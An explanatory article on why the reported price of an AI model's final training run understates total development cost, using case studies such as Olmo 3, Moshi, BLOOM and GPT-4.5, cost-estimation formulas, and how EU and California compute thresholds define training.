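# The cost of the final training run and the total cost of developing an AI capability

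## What a final training run is and what its price leaves out

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers through training. The program processes a large body of data in batches, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the program's predictions. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained mostly on text split into word fragments (tokens), and its basic task is to predict the next token. Training a large model uses hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks. Developers usually measure this work in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour.

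The cost a developer publishes for a model usually covers the final training run, which includes every stage of training that directly produced the released version. A well-known example is the $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave for its model DeepSeek-V3. Such a figure omits what the developer spent working out how to do the final run. Our World in Data warns in the notes to its chart *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* that total development costs are typically higher. At all three companies examined in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), final runs made up less than half of that spending.

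### From idea to release

Two open projects have published enough for an outsider to follow a model's development from start to finish. One is SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models. The other is Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

Almost every developer starts from the design of an existing model. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it built SmolLM3, reports that the Qwen team began with the architecture of Meta's Llama and the Kimi K2 team with that of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face developed SmolLM3 from the recipe for SmolLM2, a model about half its size.

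Developers then run small experiments, mainly ablations, which remove or change one component to measure what it contributes. In its usual ablation, Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100s (a common Nvidia GPU for AI) about a day and a half. In others, it trained the full 3-billion-parameter model, but on 100 billion tokens instead of the final run's 11 trillion. In the team's experience, it is safe to discard a change that hurts a small model. But some changes that help a small model stop helping at scale, so the team has to confirm improvements with longer, more expensive runs on models closer to the final size.

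Preparing the data is a separate project from the final training run. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text and drew a mix of about 6 trillion for the main stage of training. They also used AI models to write part of the data for later stages.

Pretraining, the long stage of next-token prediction, takes most of the GPU-hours in the final run. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in this stage, for about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages followed, one on data rich in math and code and one on long documents, bringing the base model's total training time to about 47 days.

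Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers, and in preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts at problems, and the software strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Post-training took the Olmo team about nine days. Between stages, the team ran evaluations, which are tests on standard sets of questions, to choose which saved copy of the model to carry forward and eventually release.

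The final run consists of pretraining, the two shorter stages after it, and post-training, counting only the parts that led to the released model. It does not include the small experiments, data preparation or evaluations.

In practice, it can be hard to separate the final run from the experiments around it. During fine-tuning, the Olmo team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. (The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters.) Strictly, only the runs that fed into the released model belong to the final run. The others are a hyperparameter search, which means training many versions to choose settings that the model does not learn in training. Ettinger and colleagues included all of these runs in their figure for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which was 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The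 figure also covers crashes, restarts and the evaluations between stages. It excludes the research the team did to develop its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, before quickly applying it to the large one. After the first release, the team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, so the newer version has a longer final run than the older one.

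Lawmakers have also had to decide what counts as training, because some AI rules apply only to models above a certain amount of training computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only pretraining, partly because the known relationships between computation and performance apply to that stage. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also count later modifications to the model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The July text of a U.S. House of Representatives bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), explicitly names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

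The price of a capability should cover post-training as well as pretraining, because some of the ability comes from post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), a study of the resources that went into Olmo 3, reports that reinforcement learning added 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction-following and 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning, compared with the preference-tuned model before it. Counting only the cost of pretraining would wrongly attribute those gains to pretraining.

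### What the price leaves out

The price of a final training run leaves out the money spent on other runs. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020) estimates that one run of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model cost $80,000, and that twenty full-size runs, ten for each of two configurations, cost $1.6 million. The paper gives the larger figure as an upper bound and notes that developers save a good deal by searching for a good configuration on small models first. But some search is unavoidable, and the price of the final run includes none of it. That price also excludes ablations, of which Hugging Face ran more than 100 for SmolLM3.

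The price of a final training run also leaves out failed runs and abandoned research directions. Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's main run after a trillion tokens because of a problem that had not shown up in smaller tests. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, distinguishes runs that perform too badly even to help the team choose settings from directions that the team explored properly and later dropped. Dropped directions are a normal part of research spending because the team at least learns from them where not to go next, while broken runs are closer to waste. Denain and Wu note that companies also finish whole models and never release them.

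Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by AI models, also takes computing power. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours for it. Morrison and colleagues report those hours separately because they come from a different, weaker kind of processor, so they are not equivalent to hours in the training runs. Human-made data can also cost money, for licenses and for the wages of people who write or grade examples.

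Whether the published price of a final run includes idle time during the run depends on how the price was calculated. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs generated attempts while another updated the model, and the second group spent about 75% of its time waiting for the first. A developer who multiplies reserved GPU-hours by a rental rate counts that waiting. An outsider who starts from the number of arithmetic operations in the run (FLOP, for floating-point operations) has to guess how busy the chips were. Neither method includes idle time between experiments, although the developer pays for those hours too.

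The cost of earlier systems is easy to forget because the developer paid it under another model's name. SmolLM3, for example, builds on SmolLM2. The dependence is closer in distillation, where a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that compute-based policies typically count the student's training but ignore both the teacher's training and the compute used to generate its outputs.

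The price of a final training run also leaves out pay for research staff. In a study of GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other large models, Epoch AI put this at 29–49% of development cost, including equity.

Total development cost includes the final run, development compute (all other computing used for the system before or alongside that run), staff, data and a share of the cost of earlier systems. The accounts don't determine that share, so the developer or analyst has to state it. The development multiplier is a narrower measure that covers only computing. It equals the final run plus development compute, divided by the final run.

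### Rerun cost, follower's cost and discovery cost

A capability has no single cost, even when every item is counted, because the cost depends on who is paying and what they already know.

Rerun cost is what it takes to repeat the final run with the finished recipe in hand. It answers the question of whether others can copy a system, provided that they really have the recipe. The Allen Institute published Olmo 3's data, code, intermediate versions and training logs, so an outsider could come close to paying the $2.75 million and nothing else. For most commercial models only the developer is in that position. (Where the developer has published the trained parameters, copying is cheaper still, since anyone can download the file.)

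Follower's cost is what a second developer pays to reach the same capability, using what the first has published or what it can copy. This figure is relevant to how fast a rival can catch up. Denain and Wu list several ways in which followers save money. A rival can pick up ideas from publications and rumors, train on data that the leading model generated, or study the model's behavior to infer how its developer built it. Sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible, because the rival then knows where to concentrate its effort.

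Discovery cost is what the first developer paid to develop a capability, including the search for a training recipe that worked. It includes failed experiments because nobody could have known beforehand which ones to skip. This cost is relevant to estimating what it takes to advance the frontier.

A hypothetical project shows how much the three can differ. Lab A builds a model that solves a kind of problem no earlier model could solve. Each GPU-hour costs $2. The final run takes 1 million GPU-hours, or about six weeks on 1,000 GPUs. Before that, Lab A spent 4 million GPU-hours on ablations, searches and one full-size model that it threw away. Twenty people worked on the project for a year at $300,000 each. Data cost $1 million, and Lab A assigns the project a quarter of the $12 million cost of an earlier model. Lab B reads Lab A's paper on the day of release. The paper describes the method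 but not the data or the exact settings, so Lab B needs ten people, half a year and 1 million GPU-hours for its own experiments before and during its final run.

| | Rerun cost | Follower's cost (Lab B) | Discovery cost (Lab A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Development compute | none | $2 million | $8 million |
| Staff | none | $1.5 million | $6 million |
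| Data | none | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Share of earlier model | none | none | $3 million |
| Total | $2 million | $6 million | $20 million |
| Time | 6 weeks | 6 months | 12 months |

Lab A used 5 million GPU-hours in all and 1 million in the final run, so its development multiplier is 5. The multiplier covers only computing. With other costs included, Lab A spent $20 million, ten times the price of the final run. A newspaper that reports "$2 million" is right about the final run, but that amount would not have been enough to develop the capability first. The $20 million total is more than three times what Lab B needs to catch up.

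### Pricing a gain and dating it

The bottom row of the table is about dating a capability gain, which means working out when the ability arrived and how long it took to develop. This is a separate task from working out what the gain cost, because parallel work adds to the cost without adding to calendar time. A hundred experiments run side by side cost a hundred times as much as one but take no longer. SmolLM3's main run lasted 30 days, within a project of roughly three months that started from an older recipe.

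Dating a capability also requires knowing how good the intermediate versions were, which a bill does not show. Suppose that Lab A's earlier model solved 30% of the problems on some test, the discarded one 55%, and the released one 80%. Outsiders see a jump from 30% to 80% and a six-week training run, but people inside the lab had seen a model reach 55% months earlier.

Both tasks matter for the argument about takeoff speed, which is how fast AI passes from roughly human ability to far greater ability. A fast takeoff would take weeks or months, and a slow one would take years or decades, giving people more warning. The price of development affects how many developers could get that far, and it helps show what would have to speed up for the pace to change. If AI tools halve the cost of Lab A's final run, the project saves $1 million out of $20 million. If they instead halve the cost of development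 compute, it saves $4 million, and if they also let five researchers do the work of twenty, it saves another $4.5 million. So a forecast of AI speeding up its own development depends heavily on whether AI can take over the search, which the price of the final run gives no information about.

None of this makes the slow view right by default, because a capability can arrive slowly and still spread quickly. Lab A's discovery was expensive and took a year, but Lab B had the same ability six months after the release for less than a third of what Lab A spent.

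## Estimating the price of the final run

Very few developers report both the hardware a final run used and what the run cost, so most prices in circulation are outsiders' estimates. Someone who knows the size of the cluster and the length of the run can multiply three numbers:

*cost = chips × hours × price per chip-hour*

For many models, outsiders don't know the first two but can work out roughly how much arithmetic the training involved. They can then use a second formula:

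*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour*

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's maximum rate according to its data sheet, and utilization is the share of that rate that the training job achieves. Multiplying peak FLOP per second by utilization and by 3,600 seconds gives the number of operations one GPU performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total operations by that number gives GPU-hours, and the two methods are the same from there.

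Olmo 3 is a good test of the second formula because its GPU-hours are known. For an ordinary language model, the FLOP total is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and calculating the adjustments takes about four more. With 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. At 35% utilization, the run would need about 850,000 GPU-hours, which cost $1.7 million at $2 each. The team's published schedule gives about 980,000 GPU-hours, or just under $2 million, so the estimate is 13% too low. Outsiders who price commercial models have much less information.

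### How wrong each input can be

A developer knows its chip count and running time exactly, but an outsider may have to infer the chip count from satellite images of a data center and the running time from a typical range. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (not the 2024 paper of the same title), gives a range of two to four months for recent state-of-the-art models. The chip count can also change during a run, as it did when the Olmo team doubled its cluster. The estimator then prices each period separately and adds the results.

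The FLOP total is fairly reliable if the developer has published the model's size and the number of training tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for any given token, so the formula should include only those. For reinforcement learning, an estimate that counts only the parameter updates is too low, because it leaves out the computation used to generate the attempts. Chip-hours include that computation automatically, which is an advantage for systems like AlphaGo Zero that do a lot of searching during training. If the developer has published nothing, the FLOP total can be little better than a guess. Epoch AI's estimate for Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video generator, ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 100.

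The peak rate is easy to look up, but it depends on the number format. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and going from 16 bits to 8 typically doubles the peak. Assuming 16-bit training for a run that used 8-bit numbers could therefore overstate the price by a factor of two.

Utilization is harder to estimate. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish, and the Joint Research Centre study gives 20–60% as the usual range for training language models. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assumed only 15–35% in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They based this on the H800, which has the same peak rate as the H100 but slower memory and connections to other chips. Utilization is lower still in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses the chips less efficiently than training on it. Denain and Wu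 put it at 5–20% in their main text and at 1–10% in their appendix. The middles of those ranges are about 10% and 3%, so using the appendix's range roughly triples the estimated price of the reinforcement learning stage.

The price per chip-hour is uncertain because large customers rarely pay the listed rate. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, asked cloud companies for quotes and found that prices were negotiable and could be far below the listed ones. They judged that the listed price for a three-year commitment was the closest to what a developer would pay, even for a shorter rental.

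### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 without publishing its size or its training hardware. Epoch AI estimated the price of the final run as part of a breakdown of OpenAI's spending on computing. Epoch used the first formula because it had better evidence about the cluster and the dates than about the FLOP total. For each input, it estimated a range, with a 10% chance that the true value was below the range and a 10% chance that it was above.

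| Input | Low | High | Geometric midpoint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 | Satellite images of a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 | Training probably began in May and ended in September |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 | Typical industry price of about $2 |

The geometric midpoint of a range is the square root of the product of its low and high values. It suits quantities that an estimator could get wrong by some multiple, because the ratio of the midpoint to the low value equals the ratio of the high value to the midpoint. Multiplying the number of chips by the number of days and by 24 hours gives about 185 million chip-hours. At $2.12 each, they cost about $390 million, close to Epoch's figure of roughly $400 million.

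With all three inputs at their low values the run would cost $130 million, and with all three at their high values, $1.19 billion. Both results are very unlikely. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three lie below their low values is one in a thousand. Combining the ranges on that assumption gives an 80% chance that the price was between about $205 million and $750 million. The chip count contributes more to that spread than the dates or the hourly price. The calculation also assumes that the run occupied the whole cluster from the first day to the last. If OpenAI started on part of the cluster, or used some of it for other work, the run cost less.

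### Rental, amortized and purchase prices

Epoch could reasonably use a rental price for GPT-4.5 because OpenAI owned hardly any of its computing hardware in 2024. Google trains on its own chips, so it doesn't pay an hourly rate. For owned hardware, Cottier and colleagues calculate an amortized cost, which is the share of the purchase price attributed to one run. Their figures for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, show how widely the prices of a single run can differ.

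| Price of GPT-4's final run | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware plus energy | $40 million | What the run cost an owner of the chips |
| Market rental | About $80 million | What the run would cost a customer |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | The investment needed before training can start |

The rental figure is rough because it applies an average ratio. Cottier and colleagues found that, on average across models, rental estimates were about twice the amortized ones.

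The other two figures can be reconstructed approximately. The A100 GPU used for the run sold for about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplied the cost per chip by 1.66, and the network between servers multiplied it by another 1.23, bringing it to about $30,600. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 of these chips, so the cluster cost roughly $770 million.

Chips lose value as better ones appear, and Cottier and colleagues put the loss at about 28% a year. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If the run lasted three months, it began about 21 months after A100s became available, when each chip's share of the cluster was worth about $17,400. The method counts the value the chips lost during the run as a cost of the run. Over three months, they lost about 8% of their starting value, or $35 million. Electricity adds a few million dollars, which brings the total close to the published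 $40 million.

The same calculation shows why the purchase price is not the cost of one run. When GPT-4 was finished, the chips still had about 92% of the value they had when training began, and their owner could use them for other work. Charging the full $800 million to GPT-4 would treat the hardware as free for every later model trained on that cluster, while charging it to each model would count the same money several times. The purchase price is still useful for working out who can afford to enter the field, since somebody has to buy the chips before anyone can rent them.

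Amortized cost depends heavily on the accounting rule, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the analyst says which rule produced it. An older method, in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), spreads the purchase price evenly over two years of use. Under that rule, a three-month run on the same cluster would be charged an eighth of the purchase price, or about $96 million. Cottier and colleagues get a much lower figure partly because the chips had lost 43% of their value before the run started, and their method doesn't charge GPT-4 for that loss. Their method also omits the costs of the data center building, maintenance and operating staff, which a cloud company has to recover through its prices along with a profit.

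Cottier and colleagues checked their estimates against developers' own figures for two models. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, compared with a rental estimate of $1.5 million and an amortized estimate of $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a model from an open research collaboration, the project's budget implies about $1.2 million for the final run, compared with a rental estimate of $2 million and an amortized estimate of $0.8 million. The amortized estimate was too low both times, though two models are a small sample. For models trained on GPUs, the paper's 90% range for the amortized cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate.

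### What counts as part of the run

An estimator also has to decide which work to price. A fine-tuned model's final run includes the training of its base model. Denain and Wu add up many models from one company, so if the company has released both the base model and the fine-tuned one, they count the base model only once.

The estimated price of a model like OpenAI's o1 can depend heavily on whether it includes the base model. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built this reasoning model on GPT-4o or a smaller version of it, with extra training equal to 1–30% of the base model's compute. The middle of Epoch's range for GPT-4o is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $36 million on H100s at 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. If GPT-4o was the base, the extra training would have cost between $0.4 million and $11 million at the same utilization, and more at the lower utilization typical of reinforcement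 learning. OpenAI would have paid only for this extra training to get from GPT-4o to o1, but a developer without GPT-4o would also have to pay for the base model.

Lawmakers set their thresholds in FLOP instead of dollars. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model faces extra safety obligations if the "cumulative" computation used for training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give its interpretation of "cumulative", which is not legally binding. California's threshold is ten times higher. The table compares the guidelines with the definition in California's enacted law, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws.

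| | European Commission | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Earlier training of a model used as the starting point | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | Not counted | Not mentioned |
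| Evaluations | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Margin of error | 30% | Not mentioned |

The biggest difference is over synthetic data. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards, but exempts public data. The Allen Institute published the data for Olmo 3, so the GPU-hours it spent generating text would not count, while a company that did the same work and kept the data private would have to include it. The Joint Research Centre study recommended leaving out synthetic data because other models can reuse it and an auditor can't easily tell which model generated it. For pricing, it makes more sense to list synthetic data as a separate item, since it costs the same to generate whether or not the developer publishes it.

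Neither text counts the search for a recipe as training. The Commission explicitly excludes exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. California's definition refers to the "original training run" and later modifications, which would not naturally describe a discarded experiment. In the earlier example, Lab A's 1 million GPU-hours for the final run would count under both, but its 4 million GPU-hours of development compute probably would not. A FLOP figure that a company reports to a regulator is therefore much closer to the size of its final run than to its total development compute.

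Under the EU rules, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The original compute still matters for cost accounting, even when the modifying company never paid for it.

SB 1047, a California bill that MultiState (2025) describes as similar to SB 53, would initially have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, even if they owned their chips. On H100s at 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $160 million, so a moderate fall in prices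 could have taken a run of that size below the $100 million threshold.

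## Adding experiments, hyperparameter searches and failed runs

An analyst who has priced the final run still has to add every other run the developer made along the way. If the size of each extra run is expressed as a fraction of the final run, the sum is short:

*development multiplier = 1 + number of extra runs × average size of an extra run*

A hundred experiments that each use 1% as much computing as the final run bring the multiplier to 2, as does one abandoned full-size run.

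*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) uses an older formula in which the cost of a result is proportional to the cost of processing one example, times the number of examples, times the number of hyperparameter experiments. The paper points out that most developers report only the product of the first two. The formula treats every experiment as a full-size run, so it overstates the total for developers who experiment mostly on small models.

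### Why the extra runs happen

Nobody can yet calculate from a recipe how good the resulting model will be, so developers find out by training models and testing them.

Some runs only check the software for bugs. They may last a few minutes and produce nothing usable, but a bug left in the code for a long run can waste weeks of time on hundreds of GPUs. Other runs test an idea, such as a different architecture, before the team commits to it.

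Once the design is fixed, the team still has to choose its settings, and the settings interact. The best learning rate may depend on how many examples the model processes in each batch, so tuning one at a time can miss the best combination. Trying five values for each of three settings in every combination takes 125 runs. Teams face the same problem when deciding how much web text, code and mathematics to include in the training data. Developers often make these choices using scaling-law experiments. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results to predict how a large model would do, and then discard the small models.

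Some runs also fail. The Moshi study, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, attributes failures to bugs, wrong settings and unsuitable architectures. A team usually can't tell which runs will fail until it has paid for at least part of them.

Researchers also run ablations after the final run to show which parts of a method improved the results. These ablations are part of the project's cost, but a strict estimate of the cost of reaching the capability should exclude them because the capability already exists by then.

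### Olmo 3

Morrison and colleagues published the fullest breakdown for a language model, Olmo 3. The final runs, for both model sizes and all the variants, took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours. Development took the other 82.2%, so the total was about 5.6 times the GPU-hours of the final runs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final runs cost about $3 million and all the runs together cost $16.7 million.

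| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | All runs (GPU-hours) | Development share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 4,074,000 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,481,000 | 97.5% | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 300,000 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Preference tuning | 1,900 | 67,000 | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 36,000 | 503,000 | 92.9% | 14 |
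| Reinforcement learning, generating attempts | 80,000 | 910,000 | 91.3% | 11 |
| Total | 1,485,000 | 8,335,000 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

The mid-training row covers the two shorter stages after pretraining, together with the experiments on data mixtures.

The percentages are a poor guide to which stages cost the most to develop. Preference tuning has a multiplier of 35, but all of its runs together cost only about $135,000. Pretraining has the lowest development share but the highest development cost, at 2.8 million GPU-hours or about $5.6 million. Pretraining runs are so large that a team has to do most of its experiments at a much smaller scale. The final preference-tuning run for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 661 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,300, so the team could afford to try many candidates.

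Morrison and colleagues attribute the high total to the number of stages. They count one major development cycle for a model with only pretraining and at least six for Olmo 3, each with its own settings and data to choose. That is probably part of the explanation, but post-training contributed less than one might expect. Fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning together made up 24% of development compute. The other 76% went into pretraining, mid-training and data mixing. The multiplier for those stages alone was already 4.9, and much of the search was for the right data.

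The final runs also understate the share of compute that went to reinforcement learning. It took about 8% of the GPU-hours in those runs but 17% of the GPU-hours overall.

The multiplier of 5.6 covers the whole family of models. The final run of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, including its share of the pipeline up to fine-tuning, took about 1.22 million GPU-hours. Dividing the total by that figure gives a multiplier of 6.8 for that model alone. This calculation treats the 7-billion-parameter models as experiments for the larger one, which is partly fair because the team worked out its recipe at the smaller size, but people also use those models as products. An analyst should say which of the two calculations a figure comes from.

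None of these figures includes the 4.9 million GPU-hours the team spent generating synthetic data on weaker chips. Electricity use gives a rough way to compare that work with the rest. By the study's estimates, generating data used slightly more electricity than all the final runs combined. On this measure, the multiplier is about 5.3 without data generation and 6.3 with it. An analyst who already has a separate line for data should use the lower figure to avoid counting the same work twice.

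### Moshi and the cost of novelty

Moshi is a speech model that can hold a spoken conversation in real time. Kyutai, an open-science lab in Paris, built it over nine months and shared its training logs for the paper *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*. The logs list 3,534 individual runs for the speech components. Kyutai supplied only totals for Helium, the underlying text model.

The whole project used 3.26 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $6.5 million at $2 each. Final training accounted for less than 4% of that, or about $250,000, so the project used more than 25 times as much compute as the final training run. Design and hyperparameter tuning, including directions the team later dropped, took 71% of the compute. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Ablations and safety analyses for the published paper took 11%, and the team did most of them after the model was finished.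 Without them, the ratio of total to final-training compute would still be about 23.

The number of runs would have been a poor guide to how much compute Kyutai used. Of the 3,534 logged runs, 1,472 failed, but Kyutai canceled most of those quickly, and the failed runs together used about 10% of the compute. The ablations used a similar amount in only eighty runs. At the top end, nineteen runs used 30% of the compute for the speech components. An outsider would learn much more about a project's cost from its few dozen largest runs than from its total number of runs.

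The multiplier also varied enormously between parts of the system.

| Part of Moshi | Final run as a share of all compute | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Helium, the text model | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Data generator, post-training | 10.6% | 9.4 |
| Data generator, fine-tuning | 8.2% | 12 |
| Main speech model, pretraining | 3.9% | 26 |
| Main speech model, fine-tuning | 2.0% | 50 |
| Main speech model, post-training | 0.9% | 110 |
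| Audio tokenizer | 0.9% | 110 |

The study gives a ratio of around 40 for the main speech model as a whole. Helium, a fairly ordinary language model, has a ratio close to Olmo 3's.

Novelty can raise the multiplier through both terms of the formula. A team with no existing recipe has more designs to try, so it makes more runs. Each run also tends to be larger. Developers of language models can use years of published scaling laws to judge how far to trust a small experiment. Kyutai had much less published research to rely on for speech, so it had to do more of its testing at or near full size.

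The data generator provides the best evidence for this, because the same team developed it and the main model on the same cluster. It is a text-to-speech variant of the main model that Kyutai developed later and used to produce training conversations. Post-training had a multiplier of 110 for the main model and 9.4 for the variant. Kyutai had already learned most of what it needed while developing the main model. A second developer with good information about the first one's work might make similar savings, though it would rarely know as much as a team does about its own model.

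The tokenizer, which converts sound into tokens and back, doesn't fit the pattern so well. The study classes it among the more standard parts, yet its multiplier is as high as any in the table. This is probably because its final run was small, so even an ordinary amount of tuning was many times larger. A high multiplier can therefore mean that the search was hard or that the final run was small, and an analyst can't tell which from the multiplier alone.

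The study gives two further reasons why Moshi's multiplier is so far above the published figures for language models, and both are differences in record-keeping. Kyutai was a new organization, so its logs include early exploration that an established lab would have recorded under a previous project. The logs also include debugging and other work that earlier studies often left out.

### BLOOM and the earlier OLMo models

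BigScience, a year-long research workshop, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that the final run took 1.08 million of the project's 3.46 million GPU-hours, or 31%. The multiplier from the final run to the whole project is therefore 3.2.

The final run used 37% of the total electricity, however, which gives a multiplier of 2.7. This is lower than the GPU-hour multiplier of 3.2 because 2.2 million of the hours were on V100s, an older Nvidia chip that draws less power than the A100s used for the final run. The V100's peak rate is also only about 40% of the A100's, so if utilization was the same on both, the whole project performed about twice as many operations as the final run. BLOOM's multiplier could reasonably be given as 2, 2.7 or 3.2, depending on whether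 the unit is operations, electricity or GPU-hours. The GPU-hour figure is the least suitable for estimating a price, because an hour on a V100 is worth less than an hour on an A100.

One model with 104 billion parameters accounted for more than a third of the extra electricity, using 62% as much as the final run. The team also released several of its smaller models, so some of the electricity used outside the final run was not only for BLOOM. However, the count covers only the supercomputer used for the final run, so it leaves out any work done elsewhere. *BLOOM* (2022), the model's own paper, compares its result with that of Meta's OPT-175B, whose developers estimated its total footprint at roughly twice that of its final run.

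The Allen Institute's earlier models, written OLMo, have caused some confusion. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites the 2025 study of them for the claim that extra training runs can make up at least half of a model's total footprint. The Olmo 3 study also gives the earlier result as about 50% of total compute, although it has the same lead author as the 2025 study. The Moshi study reports that final training was two thirds of the total, which leaves one third for development.

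In the 2025 study, development used 459 megawatt-hours and the final training runs used 913. Development therefore accounted for 33% of the combined energy, and the total was 1.5 times the energy of the final runs alone. The abstract's statement that development "amounted to ∼50% of that of training" is correct but easy to misread as half of the total.

Other ways of counting raise development's share somewhat, but none brings it to half. The study's list of final runs includes six models that the Allen Institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting them as development, as the definitions used here require, brings the development share to 40% and the multiplier to about 1.7. In the published GPU-hour totals, development accounts for 680,000 of 1.65 million hours, or 41%. That figure is probably too high. Dividing the electricity for the final runs by the remaining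 hours gives more power per GPU than an H100 can draw, which suggests that the hour total omits some of the final runs.

The misreading makes the change between the two generations look smaller than it was. Morrison and colleagues describe a rise in the development share from about 50% to 82%. Measured by electricity, the share rose from 33% to 81%, and the multiplier rose from 1.5 to 5.3. Some of that rise reflects a difference in scope, because the earlier study added up thirteen fully trained models from several releases, which makes the final runs look large beside the experiments. But Olmo 3 also needed ten times as much development, with 6.8 million GPU-hours compared with 680,000.

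### An early count and an early mistake

Researchers have been counting the cost of whole projects since at least 2019, when Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. One of their examples was LISA, a model Strubell had developed with other colleagues to analyze the grammar of sentences. They used the project's records to price the work at three levels.

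| What they counted | Models trained | GPU-hours | Cloud price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 120 | $52–$175 |
| One round of tuning | 24 | 2,880 | $1,238–$4,205 |
| The whole project | 4,789 | 239,942 | $103,000–$350,000 |

The LISA project cost about 2,000 times as much as training the model once. That multiplier is far larger than the ones for Olmo 3 and BLOOM because the project included thousands of runs, which averaged about 50 GPU-hours, or 42% of the 120 GPU-hours needed to train the model once. When a full training run costs about $100, researchers have little reason to shrink their experiments. LISA's multiplier doesn't apply to a large modern model, because researchers can't do thousands of runs at that relative size when the final run costs millions.

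The same paper contains a much better-known estimate that turned out to be far too high. Google researchers had improved the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, using neural architecture search, in which software trains and compares many candidate designs. Strubell and her coauthors estimated that the search had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), most of them at Google, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less.

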